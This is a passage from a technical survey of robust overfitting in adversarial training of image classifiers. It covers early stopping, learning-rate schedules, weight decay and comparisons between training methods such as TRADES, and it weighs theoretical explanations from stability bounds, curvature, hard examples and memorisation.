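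Robust overfitting can begin without a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, robust test error began rising before the first cut, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it.

They also varied the piecewise schedule itself, again recording the lowest robust error on a PreAct ResNet-18:

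| Change to the schedule | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|
| None (0.1, cut to 0.01 at epoch 100) | 46.7% |
| Cut at epoch 60 | 47.4% |
| Cut at epoch 80 | 46.9% |
| Start at 0.3 | 48.7% |
| Start at 0.5 | 51.0% |
| Cut to 0.006 | 46.0% |
| Cut to 0.05 | 49.3% |

A deeper cut to the learning rate helped a little and a shallower one hurt. The timing of the cut mattered much less. Cutting 40 epochs earlier lowered the result by only 0.7 points, which may be within the variation between runs. Most of the first 100 epochs at the high learning rate therefore seem to add little, so the schedule could be much shorter.

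### Early stopping

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out data. Choosing it by test error would leak test-set information into the choice, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those. The chosen PreAct ResNet-18 had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

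A sample of 1,000 images is enough to detect the decline easily, which is several points. A robust error near 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points at this sample size, but all the checkpoints are evaluated on the same images, so much of the sampling error is common to them and cancels when they are compared.

Early stopping reduces robust overfitting and also shortens training. PGD-10 training takes 11 passes per image in each epoch, so 200 epochs take 2,200 passes per image, while stopping at epoch 105 takes 1,155. If the learning rate is cut at epoch 60 and training stops five epochs later, the total is 715, about a third of the full run. Attacking 1,000 held-out images after every epoch to decide when to stop adds about 2% to the computation. Many researchers instead run the full schedule and pick the best checkpoint afterwards, which improves the network but saves no computation.

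Someone who knows in advance how long to train can set the schedule to end at that point. Rice and colleagues did this with FGSM training and a cyclic learning rate. Their 50-epoch run ended at 53.2% robust error under PGD, about as good as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with a piecewise schedule (53.7%). The network was undertrained with too few epochs and overfitted with too many. Finding the right length takes trial runs, which reported training times rarely include.

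Short schedules also make robust overfitting harder to see. When Rice and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with TRADES, robust accuracy did not decline on the method's own 100-epoch schedule, but it did on a 200-epoch schedule. A comparison between runs of different lengths, such as the 200-epoch and 60-epoch runs of Wang, Song and colleagues, therefore needs to include the longer run's best checkpoint as well as its last. Otherwise the shorter schedule may look better only because it ended sooner.

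### Why stopping early leaves most of the problem

Early stopping removes the best-to-final drop almost by definition, because it keeps a checkpoint close to the best one. Even at that checkpoint, Rice and colleagues' WideResNet misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images.

Early stopping shrinks the robust generalisation gap, but mostly because the network fits the training set less well. At every network width Rice and colleagues tried, robust training error was higher at the best checkpoint than at the end of training. Suppose robust training accuracy is 70% at the best checkpoint and 95% at the end (both figures are invented). With the measured test accuracies of 56.8% and 48.6%, the gap is about 13 points at the best checkpoint and 46 at the end. Early stopping then cuts the gap by 33 points, of which 8 come from higher accuracy on test images and 25 from lower accuracy on training images.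 A smaller gap alone therefore does not show that robust overfitting has decreased, although *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) interprets it that way.

### Regularisation and data augmentation

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting. ℓ1 regularisation adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights to the loss, while ℓ2 regularisation, better known as weight decay, penalises their squares. Cutout hides a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. For each remedy, they searched over a range of strengths and reported the best one. The robust errors below are for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10.

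| Method | Best checkpoint | Final network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 points |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 points |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 points |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 points |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 points |

The paper's table lists the increase for ℓ2 regularisation as 55.2, a misprint for 8.8. The final error is also uncertain, because a fuller table in the appendix gives it as 51.4%, which would make the increase 5.0 points.

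None of the remedies did as well at the end of training as early stopping alone. Combining them with early stopping gained almost nothing, with robust error at their best checkpoints ranging from 46.3% to 48.6%. Mixup also raised clean error to 23.3% at the end of training, compared with 18.2% for the early-stopped network. Only extra unlabelled images, a more resource-intensive remedy, clearly improved on early stopping.

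With the heaviest ℓ1 or ℓ2 regularisation, robust error was the same on the training and test sets throughout the run, so there was neither a robust generalisation gap nor robust overfitting. The gap closed because robust error was high on the training set too, and the resulting networks were less robust on the test set than the early-stopped one.

### Wider networks and double descent

Double descent is one explanation for why long training does no harm in the ordinary setting. As a model becomes more complex, its test error falls, rises around the point where the model can just fit the training data, then falls again. Training for longer and enlarging the network both let a model fit more complicated functions, so one might expect both to reduce test error eventually.

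In Rice and colleagues' experiments, only enlarging the network helped. They trained 28-layer WideResNets of many widths, and the robust test error of the final networks followed a double descent curve as width increased. The second descent began at about five times the standard width, well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images. At every width, however, the final network was worse than the best checkpoint.

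| Width factor | Best checkpoint | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the width lowered the best robust error by 1.4 points and the final error by 2.6, which are small gains for roughly four times the computation in each pass. Stopping early reduced the error much more. The small PreAct ResNet-18, stopped early, had a lower robust error (46.9%) than the network of width 20 trained to the end.

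The bump in the curve depends on the network's activation function, the non-linear step between layers. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares two such functions. As the network got wider, robust test error showed double descent with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, but kept falling with SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape.

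Later work partly revised the conclusion about training time. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) extends adversarial training to 1,000 epochs and also finds double descent over epochs, across several architectures and learning-rate schedules. On this account, the 200-epoch runs ended while robust test error was still rising, and a piecewise schedule may delay the second fall. This changes the interpretation of robust overfitting more than the practical advice, because early stopping halves the computation of a full run, while waiting for the second fall multiplies it several times.

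Simple models suggest that the attack's strength determines where such curves bend. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) finds that clean error in adversarially trained linear regression shows double descent as the number of parameters per training example grows, and that the position of the peak shifts with ε. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) varies the amount of data instead. In its one-dimensional Gaussian model, test loss falls steadily with more data if ε is at most about half the signal's strength. For somewhat larger ε, the loss falls, rises and falls again, and for large enough ε it keeps rising however much data is added.

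### TRADES, weight decay and fair comparisons

Early stopping changed how researchers ranked training methods. Rice and colleagues concluded that it could, by itself, match the gains that nearly all newer methods had made over PGD training. One of these methods, TRADES, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial advance. But its code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped at epoch 76, so the TRADES network was in effect stopped early, while the PGD network it was compared with was not. When Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early too, using the same architecture and the same PGD-20 test, they reached 42.3%. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

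That conclusion turned out to depend on weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings behind 21 published results on CIFAR-10. Total training time ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, weight decay took three different values, and only two of the methods stopped training early. On a WideResNet-34-10, raising weight decay from 1×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ increased robust accuracy from 49.5% to 56.6% under PGD-10 and from 46.4% to 52.2% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. These figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, so early stopping does not remove the difference.

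Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ for PGD training and 2×10⁻⁴, the value in the original TRADES code, for TRADES. Pang and colleagues trained models with both methods at both values. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-34-10.

| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES leads by about two points when both methods use the same weight decay, but PGD training leads by about one point when it alone uses the larger value. Pang and colleagues pointed out in a presentation of the work that this explains why three papers had ranked the two methods differently. The lesson about early stopping still holds, since TRADES also gets worse with long training, but the claim that PGD training equals TRADES does not hold.

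The TRADES code and Rice and colleagues' PGD code also handled batch normalisation differently. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance. During an attack, the code can take these statistics from the current batch ("train mode") or from stored averages ("eval mode"). Pang and colleagues report that the differences between the two codes' settings can together shift robust accuracy by about 5 points. Nearly all of that seems to come from weight decay, since changing the batch-normalisation mode alone moved robust accuracy by less than 0.6 points across six architectures. Eval mode did raise clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

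Settings such as weight decay can distort how much robust accuracy faster training appears to lose. Pang and colleagues also trained the same architecture with FGSM for 15 epochs. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.0% with a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ and 44.1% with 5×10⁻⁴, which is 5.7 and 8.1 points below PGD training at the same settings. A researcher who used the smaller value, the old default in Mądry and colleagues' code, would therefore underestimate the loss from the faster method.

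The right training length may also depend on weight decay, because with a smaller value the network learned faster at first and began overfitting sooner. Batch size matters too, since large batches are a common way to shorten training. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 images at an unchanged learning rate lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.5%. Differences of a point or two between schedules mean little unless the experimenters matched these settings or tuned them for each schedule.

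### Findings from 2025 and 2026

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) observed robust overfitting when they trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Robust accuracy rose from 36.9% at epoch 10 to a peak of 47.8% at epoch 108, then fell to 42.5% by the end. The final network was still more robust than the epoch-10 checkpoint.

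They also showed that the decline depends on the perturbation radius. It was mild at 2/255, grew to 5.3 points at 8/255, then shrank to 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. The smaller decline at the larger radii does not indicate better training, because robustness there was poor from the start, with a best accuracy of only 31.3% at 16/255. The cause of the decline is still disputed. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, for example, Lee and Chung (2026) trace it to training images that a given network cannot learn to classify robustly.

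The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, considerably affects the size of the drop. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice, with AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately, and Muon, which balances the updates across each weight matrix. Each run lasted 100 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Auto-PGD ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255.

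| Network | Optimiser | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | SGD | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AdamW | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Muon | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | SGD | 31.0% | 26.2% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | Muon | 30.4% | 19.9% |

On the WideResNet, AdamW's robust accuracy was four points higher than SGD's at the last checkpoint but nearly two points lower at the best checkpoint. Muon had a smaller drop than SGD on the WideResNet but a much larger one on the transformer. Yan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against two kinds of attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell from 22.2% to 8.4% with SGD and from 19.0% to 9.3% with Muon. These drops are consistent with the large declines that Rice and colleagues saw on ImageNet when they continued training published networks. A fourth optimiser,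 SAM, showed no decline when trained and tested against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, but it needs an extra backward computation at every step to perturb the weights. Yan and colleagues still recommend early stopping, based on robust accuracy on held-out images.

They also report that on a PreAct ResNet-18, Muon matched SGD's robustness in about a third of the training time. Muon reached roughly 40% robust accuracy by epochs 10 to 15, when SGD was at 25% to 35%. However, SGD was still at its initial learning rate, which wasn't due to be cut until about epoch 33. Rice and colleagues lost little by making the cut earlier, so doing the same here might close much of the difference.

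Longer training does not always hurt robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) finds that heavy data augmentation makes the learning problem harder and calls for longer training, especially for architectures that keep the same resolution across layers. Without heavy augmentation, transformers behave much like other networks. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) finds that longer training does not improve robustness under PGD-20 for either of the two transformers it tests, and may even reduce it.

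Early stopping now has some theoretical support. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that estimators which fit their training data very closely cannot achieve the best possible error under attack. Its simulations suggest that robustness may require stopping gradient descent considerably earlier than when clean error is lowest. The WideResNet run on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, since its clean error was still falling after its robust error had begun to rise.

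Preventing the decline does not by itself produce a more robust network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes BETA-AT, which treats the attack and the training step as two linked problems with different objectives. In a test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robustness under ordinary PGD-10 training peaked as usual after the cut at epoch 100 and then declined, while under BETA-AT it did not decline. BETA-AT was far more robust than the older methods at the last checkpoint but about as robust at the best one, so stopping the older methods early removes most of its advantage.

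## Explanations of why longer training hurts robust accuracy

Stopping training early avoids the late decline in robust test accuracy but does not explain it. Some researchers argue that attacks make training oversensitive to individual examples, or that a low learning rate lets the network move into sharply curved regions of the loss. Others attribute the decline to the network memorising attacked training images, or to changes in those images as the network learns. These explanations overlap, and no experiment has yet decided between them.

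### Algorithmic stability

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the result. Let S and S′ be two training sets that differ in one example, let A(S) be the weights after training on S, and let h(θ, z) be the loss of a network with weights θ on example z. The algorithm is s-uniformly stable if, for every such pair of training sets and every z,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S), z) - h(A(S'), z)\big] \le s$$

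where the average is over the random choices made in training. Stability limits overfitting because replacing a training example turns it into an unseen one. If that changes the loss on it by at most s, the average loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most s.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to the attacked loss. The standard proof for ordinary training relies on the gradient changing gradually with the weights, and the attack's maximisation breaks that condition. For example, if a network has one weight θ and loss θx, and the attacker can move x by up to ε from x = 0, the worst-case loss is ε|θ|. Its gradient is −ε when θ is negative and +ε when θ is positive, so the gradients at two weights on either side of zero differ by 2ε, however close the weights are.

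The general case works the same way. The gradient of the attacked loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input. Two sets of weights can have different worst-case inputs, but both inputs lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. Suppose the ordinary gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the weights and by at most L_z per unit of change in the input. Then

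$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1,z)-\nabla h(\theta_2,z)\| \le \beta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + \eta, \qquad \eta = 2L_z\varepsilon$$

Xiao and colleagues use the term η-approximate smoothness for this property. In the one-weight example L_z is 1, and the jump is exactly η.

The bound on the gap follows from three more assumptions. The attacked loss is convex in the weights, which rules out separate valleys. Its gradient is never longer than L, and the learning rate α_t at step t is at most 1/β. Now run stochastic gradient descent on S and S′ from the same starting weights and in the same order, one example per step, and follow the distance between the two runs:

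1. Most steps use the same example in both runs. If the loss were smooth and convex, such a step could not push the runs apart. With approximate smoothness it can, by at most α_tη.
2. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most α_tL, so the distance grows by at most 2α_tL.
3. The expected distance therefore grows by at most α_t(η + 2L/n) per step. Adding up T steps and multiplying by L, which converts a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives

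$$\text{expected gap} \;\le\; L\Big(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

Without an attacker, η is zero and only the second term remains. If every constant is 1, ε is 8/255 and n is 50,000, then η is about 0.063 and 2L/n is 0.00004, so the first term is about 1,600 times the second. More data shrinks only the second term, so doubling the dataset would lower the bound by about 0.03%.

Both terms grow with training length, while the error from incomplete optimisation falls. Xiao and colleagues add the two to find the best time to stop at a constant learning rate α:

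$$T^* = \frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta + 2L^2/n}}$$

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. With the constants above, the attack makes T* about 40 times shorter. A cyclic learning rate that peaks at 2α adds up to the same total as a constant rate of α over the same number of steps, so in this theory its only advantage is that it finishes sooner.

The theory also covers training attacks that miss the true worst case. If an attack can miss it by a distance of up to Δε, the bound on the gap contains ε + Δε in place of ε, so weaker attacks have a larger bound. Xiao and colleagues say that this agrees with practice. But two permitted inputs are never more than 2ε apart, so even the weakest attack can at most triple the first term. They concede that the bound has the same order for every attack and suggest that their assumptions or the stability framework may be too weak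 to show a bigger difference. The result gives a reason to expect a wider gap from single-step attacks, which take less compute, but does not prove it.

### Where the stability bound falls short

Neural networks do not have convex losses. Xiao and colleagues prove a bound for non-convex losses that also grows with ε and T, but it requires the learning rate to shrink as 1/t, unlike a schedule that stays at 0.1 for 100 epochs. Their bound for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate everywhere, does not grow with training time, so even in theory an attacker alone is not enough to make long training harmful.

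The predicted trends do appear in a truly convex setting. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, trained logistic regression on artificial data divided among ten machines that average their weights with their neighbours'. The robust generalisation gap grew with both the perturbation radius and the number of steps. Xiao and colleagues found a similar trend when they trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate of 0.01. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, over a range from 2/255 to 10/255. In Wei and colleagues' runs, however, the late decline was smaller at 16/255 than at 8/255. A small gap can't refute an upper bound, but this bound doesn't explain why the decline would shrink.

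The bound is also very loose. With batches of 128 images, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 78,000 steps. Under the usual schedule, which cuts the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001, the learning rates over all steps add up to about 4,100. With every constant set to 1, the bound on the gap in loss is then about 260, while random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The bound also grows fastest at the wrong time. About 95% of the sum accumulates before the first cut. After that, the bound grows ten times more slowly, just when measured robust accuracy begins its long decline.

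The bound is loose partly because its proof treats every step as the worst case. In the one-weight example, two runs on either side of zero can move apart by almost 2αε in one step, but the next step brings them back together. The proof adds up the separations as if the runs never came back. Xiao and colleagues also prove that for some losses the distance between the runs grows at least in proportion to η√T, so the true growth rate may lie between √T and T.

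An older bound by Xing and colleagues has a term proportional to √T that does not depend on ε. Xiao and colleagues criticise the bound for being the same for weak and strong attackers. But if all constants are again 1, it is smaller than the newer bound after about 250 steps, which is less than one epoch, so it gives the better guarantee for training runs of realistic length.

The benefit of more data is the hardest fact for the stability account to explain. Schmidt and colleagues found that robust test accuracy kept rising with the number of training images, n, but the dominant term of the bound does not contain n. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) refined the bound to reflect the data distribution and the starting weights. The refined bound still has a term proportional to εT that more data cannot reduce, and it covers only a single pass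 through the training set.

### Curvature and noise after a learning-rate cut

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, address the timing directly. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which treats the outcome of training as a cloud of possible weights Q instead of a single point. The cloud represents the randomness of gradient descent on small batches. With high probability, the cloud's average robust loss on new data is at most

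$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[\text{robust training loss}\big] + \frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \text{constant}$$

P is a distribution chosen before seeing the data, the KL divergence measures how far Q differs from P, and b is a positive number that weights this term. Earlier bounds of this kind apply to one finished network. Xu and Zhang instead calculate how Q changes from step to step, assuming that Q is Gaussian and that the loss is roughly quadratic near Q's centre.

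Two parts of the resulting bound respond strongly to a cut in the learning rate:

$$\frac12\sum_i \lambda_i\sigma_i^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2b}\sum_i \ln \sigma_i^2$$

For each direction i in the space of weights, λᵢ is the curvature of the loss and σᵢ² is the spread of the cloud. The first part, the curvature-weighted variance, is large when the cloud extends in directions where the loss rises steeply. The second part penalises a narrow cloud. Once training has settled at a learning rate α with momentum κ, the share of each update carried over to the next,

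$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\alpha}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{2-\alpha\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)}$$

where γᵢ is the variance of the gradient between batches. Training is stable only if λᵢ is below 2(1+κ)/α. With the usual momentum of 0.9, that caps the curvature at 38 for a learning rate of 0.1, 380 for 0.01 and 3,800 for 0.001.

On this account, the high initial learning rate keeps the network out of sharply curved regions. When the rate falls tenfold at epoch 100, the curvature and the gradient noise stay about the same at first, so the cloud contracts and the variance term drops roughly tenfold. The penalty for a narrow cloud rises only logarithmically, which would explain why robust accuracy suddenly improves after the cut. The lower rate then lets the network move into steeper regions to fit the attacked images more closely. In Xu and Zhang's run with a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10,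 the largest curvatures quadrupled between epochs 100 and 150 and the gradient noise doubled. The variance term gradually increased again as robust test error rose.

In ordinary training, curvature also grew after the first cut but dropped almost to zero after the second. Xu and Zhang argue that this drop cannot happen in adversarial training, because reaching a low attacked loss requires high curvature in at least a few directions.

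The theory is consistent with Rice and colleagues' suggestion that overfitting begins once the learning rate is low enough. *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (2023) models training in continuous time and reaches a related conclusion, that robust generalisation improves as the ratio of learning rate to batch size increases. This would explain why Pang and colleagues lost robust accuracy with larger batches and recovered most of it by raising the learning rate in proportion.

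However, the curvature matters less in the formula than in the explanation. The cloud is narrower in steeper directions, so λᵢ largely cancels out of λᵢσᵢ². Even if the curvature started at its cap of 38, quadrupling it at a learning rate of 0.01 would raise the term by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 2 for the doubling of the noise. The variance term also comes from the cloud's average training loss, not from the divergence term, which allows for the difference between training and test loss. Xu and Zhang found that the part of the divergence that depends on the cloud's width stayed roughly constant between cuts. Finally, falling variance cannot be sufficient for better robustness, because the second cut, at epoch 150, made the variance term drop sharply again, but robust test accuracy got worse in that stage.

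### Hard training images

The memorisation account starts from differences between training images. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty, measured as the average loss on the attacked image over all epochs. The easiest images of a class looked much alike, while the hardest were more varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled.

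Liu and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on different sets of 10,000 images, each with equal numbers from every class. Under PGD training, robust test accuracy did not decline with the easiest images, but it declined as usual with a random selection. Training failed with the hardest images, and overfitting was more severe. An estimated upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant (its steepest rate of change) was 39 times as high for the hardest images as for the easiest.

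They also trained on the full dataset and tracked ten groups of images, ranked from hardest to easiest. The network fitted the easy groups first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups as robust test error rose.

A linear model supports the link. Liu and colleagues consider data from several Gaussian sources, where source k has a distance r_k between its class centres and the midpoint, so a small r_k makes the examples hard. If a classifier trains only on source l, and there are many more inputs than examples, its robust test error is

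$$\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here p_k is the share of test examples from source k, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and g increases with r_l. Easier training examples therefore give a lower robust error, and the advantage grows with ε.

This theorem compares training on hard examples with training on equally many easy ones. It does not show that adding hard examples to easy ones does harm, and in experiments by Liu and colleagues that added images in order of difficulty, the larger sets gave better networks, provided that training stopped early. The evidence from the ten groups is also partly circular, because an image counts as hard if its average loss over training is high, which practically guarantees that the network fits it late.

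Experiments that directly changed how the network trains give stronger support. Liu and colleagues modified a fast method that reuses each image's attack from the previous epoch, and trained a WideResNet-34 for 38 epochs. Giving hard images less weight raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5% to 46.2%. Replacing the fixed labels with targets that partly follow the network's own predictions raised it to 51.2%. The second change makes hard images easier to fit, but it softens the targets for all images, so the gain may not come entirely from the hard ones.

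### Why a network might memorise instead

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, offer a reason why training would end in memorisation. A classifier can behave in two ways at once. Within ε of any training image it returns that image's label, and everywhere else it follows an ordinary, non-robust classifier:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon \text{ for some training image } x_i\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

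If training images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, the regions of radius ε around them don't overlap, so a classifier can give every point in each region the label of the image at its centre. This classifier has perfect robust accuracy on the training set and can have good clean accuracy on new images, but an attacker may still be able to fool it on new images, as with the networks that Rice and colleagues trained.

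Li and Li compare the network sizes needed to memorise the training images robustly and to be robust on new inputs. If an ordinary classifier needs a number of weights polynomial in the input dimension D, adding the memorised regions for N training images takes only about N·D more weights, up to logarithmic factors. But on some data distributions, any network that is robust on new inputs needs a number of weights exponential in D. For CIFAR-10, N·D is about 154 million, which is more than the number of weights in a WideResNet-34-10. That network still fits almost all its attacked training images, so real networks must memorise with fewer weights than the construction uses.

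The exponential figure is for the worst distribution, and photographs may be much easier. Experiments with real networks at least agree on the direction. Li and Li trained 34-layer WideResNets of four widths on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against PGD at 8/255:

| Width factor | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2% | 43.4% | 20.8 points |
| 2 | 79.8% | 43.7% | 36.1 points |
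| 5 | 97.4% | 46.3% | 51.1 points |
| 10 | 99.6% | 50.1% | 49.5 points |

Going from width 1 to width 2 raised robust training accuracy by almost 16 points but robust test accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the extra capacity almost entirely improved the fit to the training set. Extra capacity substantially improved robustness on new images only in the widest network.

The size comparison says which networks exist, not which one training finds. Li and Li therefore also analyse gradient descent on a small convolutional network. As in Zhang, Ding and colleagues' transformer model, each artificial image has one signal patch among patches of noise. The attacker may weaken only the signal, and ε is almost as large as the signal's strength. Training has three phases:

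1. The network quickly learns part of the signal, enough to classify clean images.
2. Signal learning almost stops, because the attacked images contain hardly any signal.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training image until it classifies the attacked versions correctly.

At the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, while robust test error is close to one half or higher. In a simulation with 20 training examples, clean test accuracy was 98.5%, and robust accuracy was 100% on the training set but 17.5% on the test set. But Li and Li set the radius equal to the signal's strength in that simulation, so the attacker could erase the signal that distinguishes the two classes. No classifier could have done better than guessing against such an attacker, so we can learn little about training from the poor robust test accuracy.

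The analysis explains the robust generalisation gap better than it explains why robust test accuracy peaks and then falls. The network keeps the part of the signal it learned in the first phase, so nothing in the theorem causes the fall. Accuracy would fall if memorising damaged something the network had already learned, and the growth in Lipschitz constants in Liu and colleagues' experiments suggests that it does.

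### Attacked images that become harder to learn

The training images keep changing during adversarial training because every weight update changes the attacks. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) study the distribution of attacked images at each stage of training, which they call the induced distribution. They saved checkpoints during PGD training and used each one to attack the whole training and test sets. For each checkpoint, they trained a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, without any further attacks, and tested it on the attacked test images.

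On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error was 3.6% with attacks from the 80th checkpoint and 23.9% with attacks from the 120th. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%. The increase coincided with the start of robust overfitting. On MNIST, which showed no robust overfitting, the error stayed low throughout. Stronger weight decay in the original run lowered both the robust generalisation gap and the new network's error.

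Tian and Mao link the increase to local dispersion. They start the attack from two random points near the same image and measure the squared distance between the two results. They prove that the gap on the induced distribution is at most

$$\frac{2B_1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(\sqrt{\text{average dispersion}}+\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon\Big)+\frac{B_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where B₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the input, and B₂ depends on the largest possible loss and the required confidence. In their experiments dispersion rose during training. The attacked images moved closer to the originals, but in more varied directions. Tian and Mao suggest that the boundary between classes becomes more contorted as the network memorises attacked images, so attacks from nearby points head in different directions.

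The bound can account for only part of the effect. Two permitted changes are at most 2√d·ε apart, so dispersion can at most triple the bracketed term, from √d·ε to 3√d·ε, but the measured error rose more than sixfold. If memorisation contorts the boundary, dispersion is a result of memorisation rather than a separate cause.

Tian and Mao's experiment also assumes that the attacked training and test images come from the same distribution, which may be false. The network that produced the attacks had trained on the training images but not the test images. Once it has memorised the training set, its attacks on the two sets may differ systematically, and a new network trained on one would then do badly on the other even if neither had become harder to learn. The attack also uses the correct label, so early in training its changes to the images may reveal the label to the new network. The rise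 in error could partly come from the loss of that clue.

### Features that are robust only on the training set

In *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue that robust accuracy declines once what they call non-effective features dominate learning. These features are robust on the training set but not on the test set, meaning that their relation to the label survives the attack only on training images. Some features become non-effective as the network fits its training images better than new ones.

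In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues changed the training data at epoch 100, just before the decline. Robust overfitting fell greatly when they removed attacked images with a loss below 1.5, meaning those where the network gave the correct class a probability above 22%. It did not when they trained on the clean versions of these images instead. They conclude that the cause lies in the original images and not in the perturbations.

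The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because training on clean images can itself reduce robustness. A related experiment varied the radius of the training attack on the low-loss images only. The table gives results for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training radius for low-loss images | Final clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop |
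|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 45.2% | 36.6% | 8.6 points |
| 8/255 | 83.9% | 47.7% | 41.4% | 6.3 points |
| 12/255 | 80.9% | 48.6% | 45.4% | 3.2 points |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 49.1% | 46.2% | 2.9 points |
| 20/255 | 74.0% | 48.2% | 45.5% | 2.7 points |

The final network was less robust when the low-loss images were left unattacked than when they received the normal attack. So training on clean versions was itself a cause of lost robustness in the group that used them. Stronger attacks on these images reduced the drop and, up to 16/255, improved the best checkpoint, but they considerably lowered clean accuracy.

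The account does explain why the decline is worst at intermediate radii. A larger radius leaves more features open to attack, but at a very large radius the network can't fit its training set well, so its performance on training and test images stays closer. By the same reasoning, extra data should help only if it narrows this gap in performance.

Nobody has measured non-effective features independently of the gap they are meant to explain. Yu and colleagues use them to explain why two opposite reweighting methods both reduce robust overfitting, one by giving low-loss images less influence and the other by making their loss larger. An explanation that fits both results is hard to refute. The success of the first method, which favours hard images, is also doubtful, since Liu and colleagues report that it later proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

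### Experiments that would separate the explanations

All these accounts predict that robust accuracy falls when a network trains long enough to fit its attacked training images closely, and that early stopping should help. Neither observation therefore favours one account over another, though the accounts do conflict on other points.

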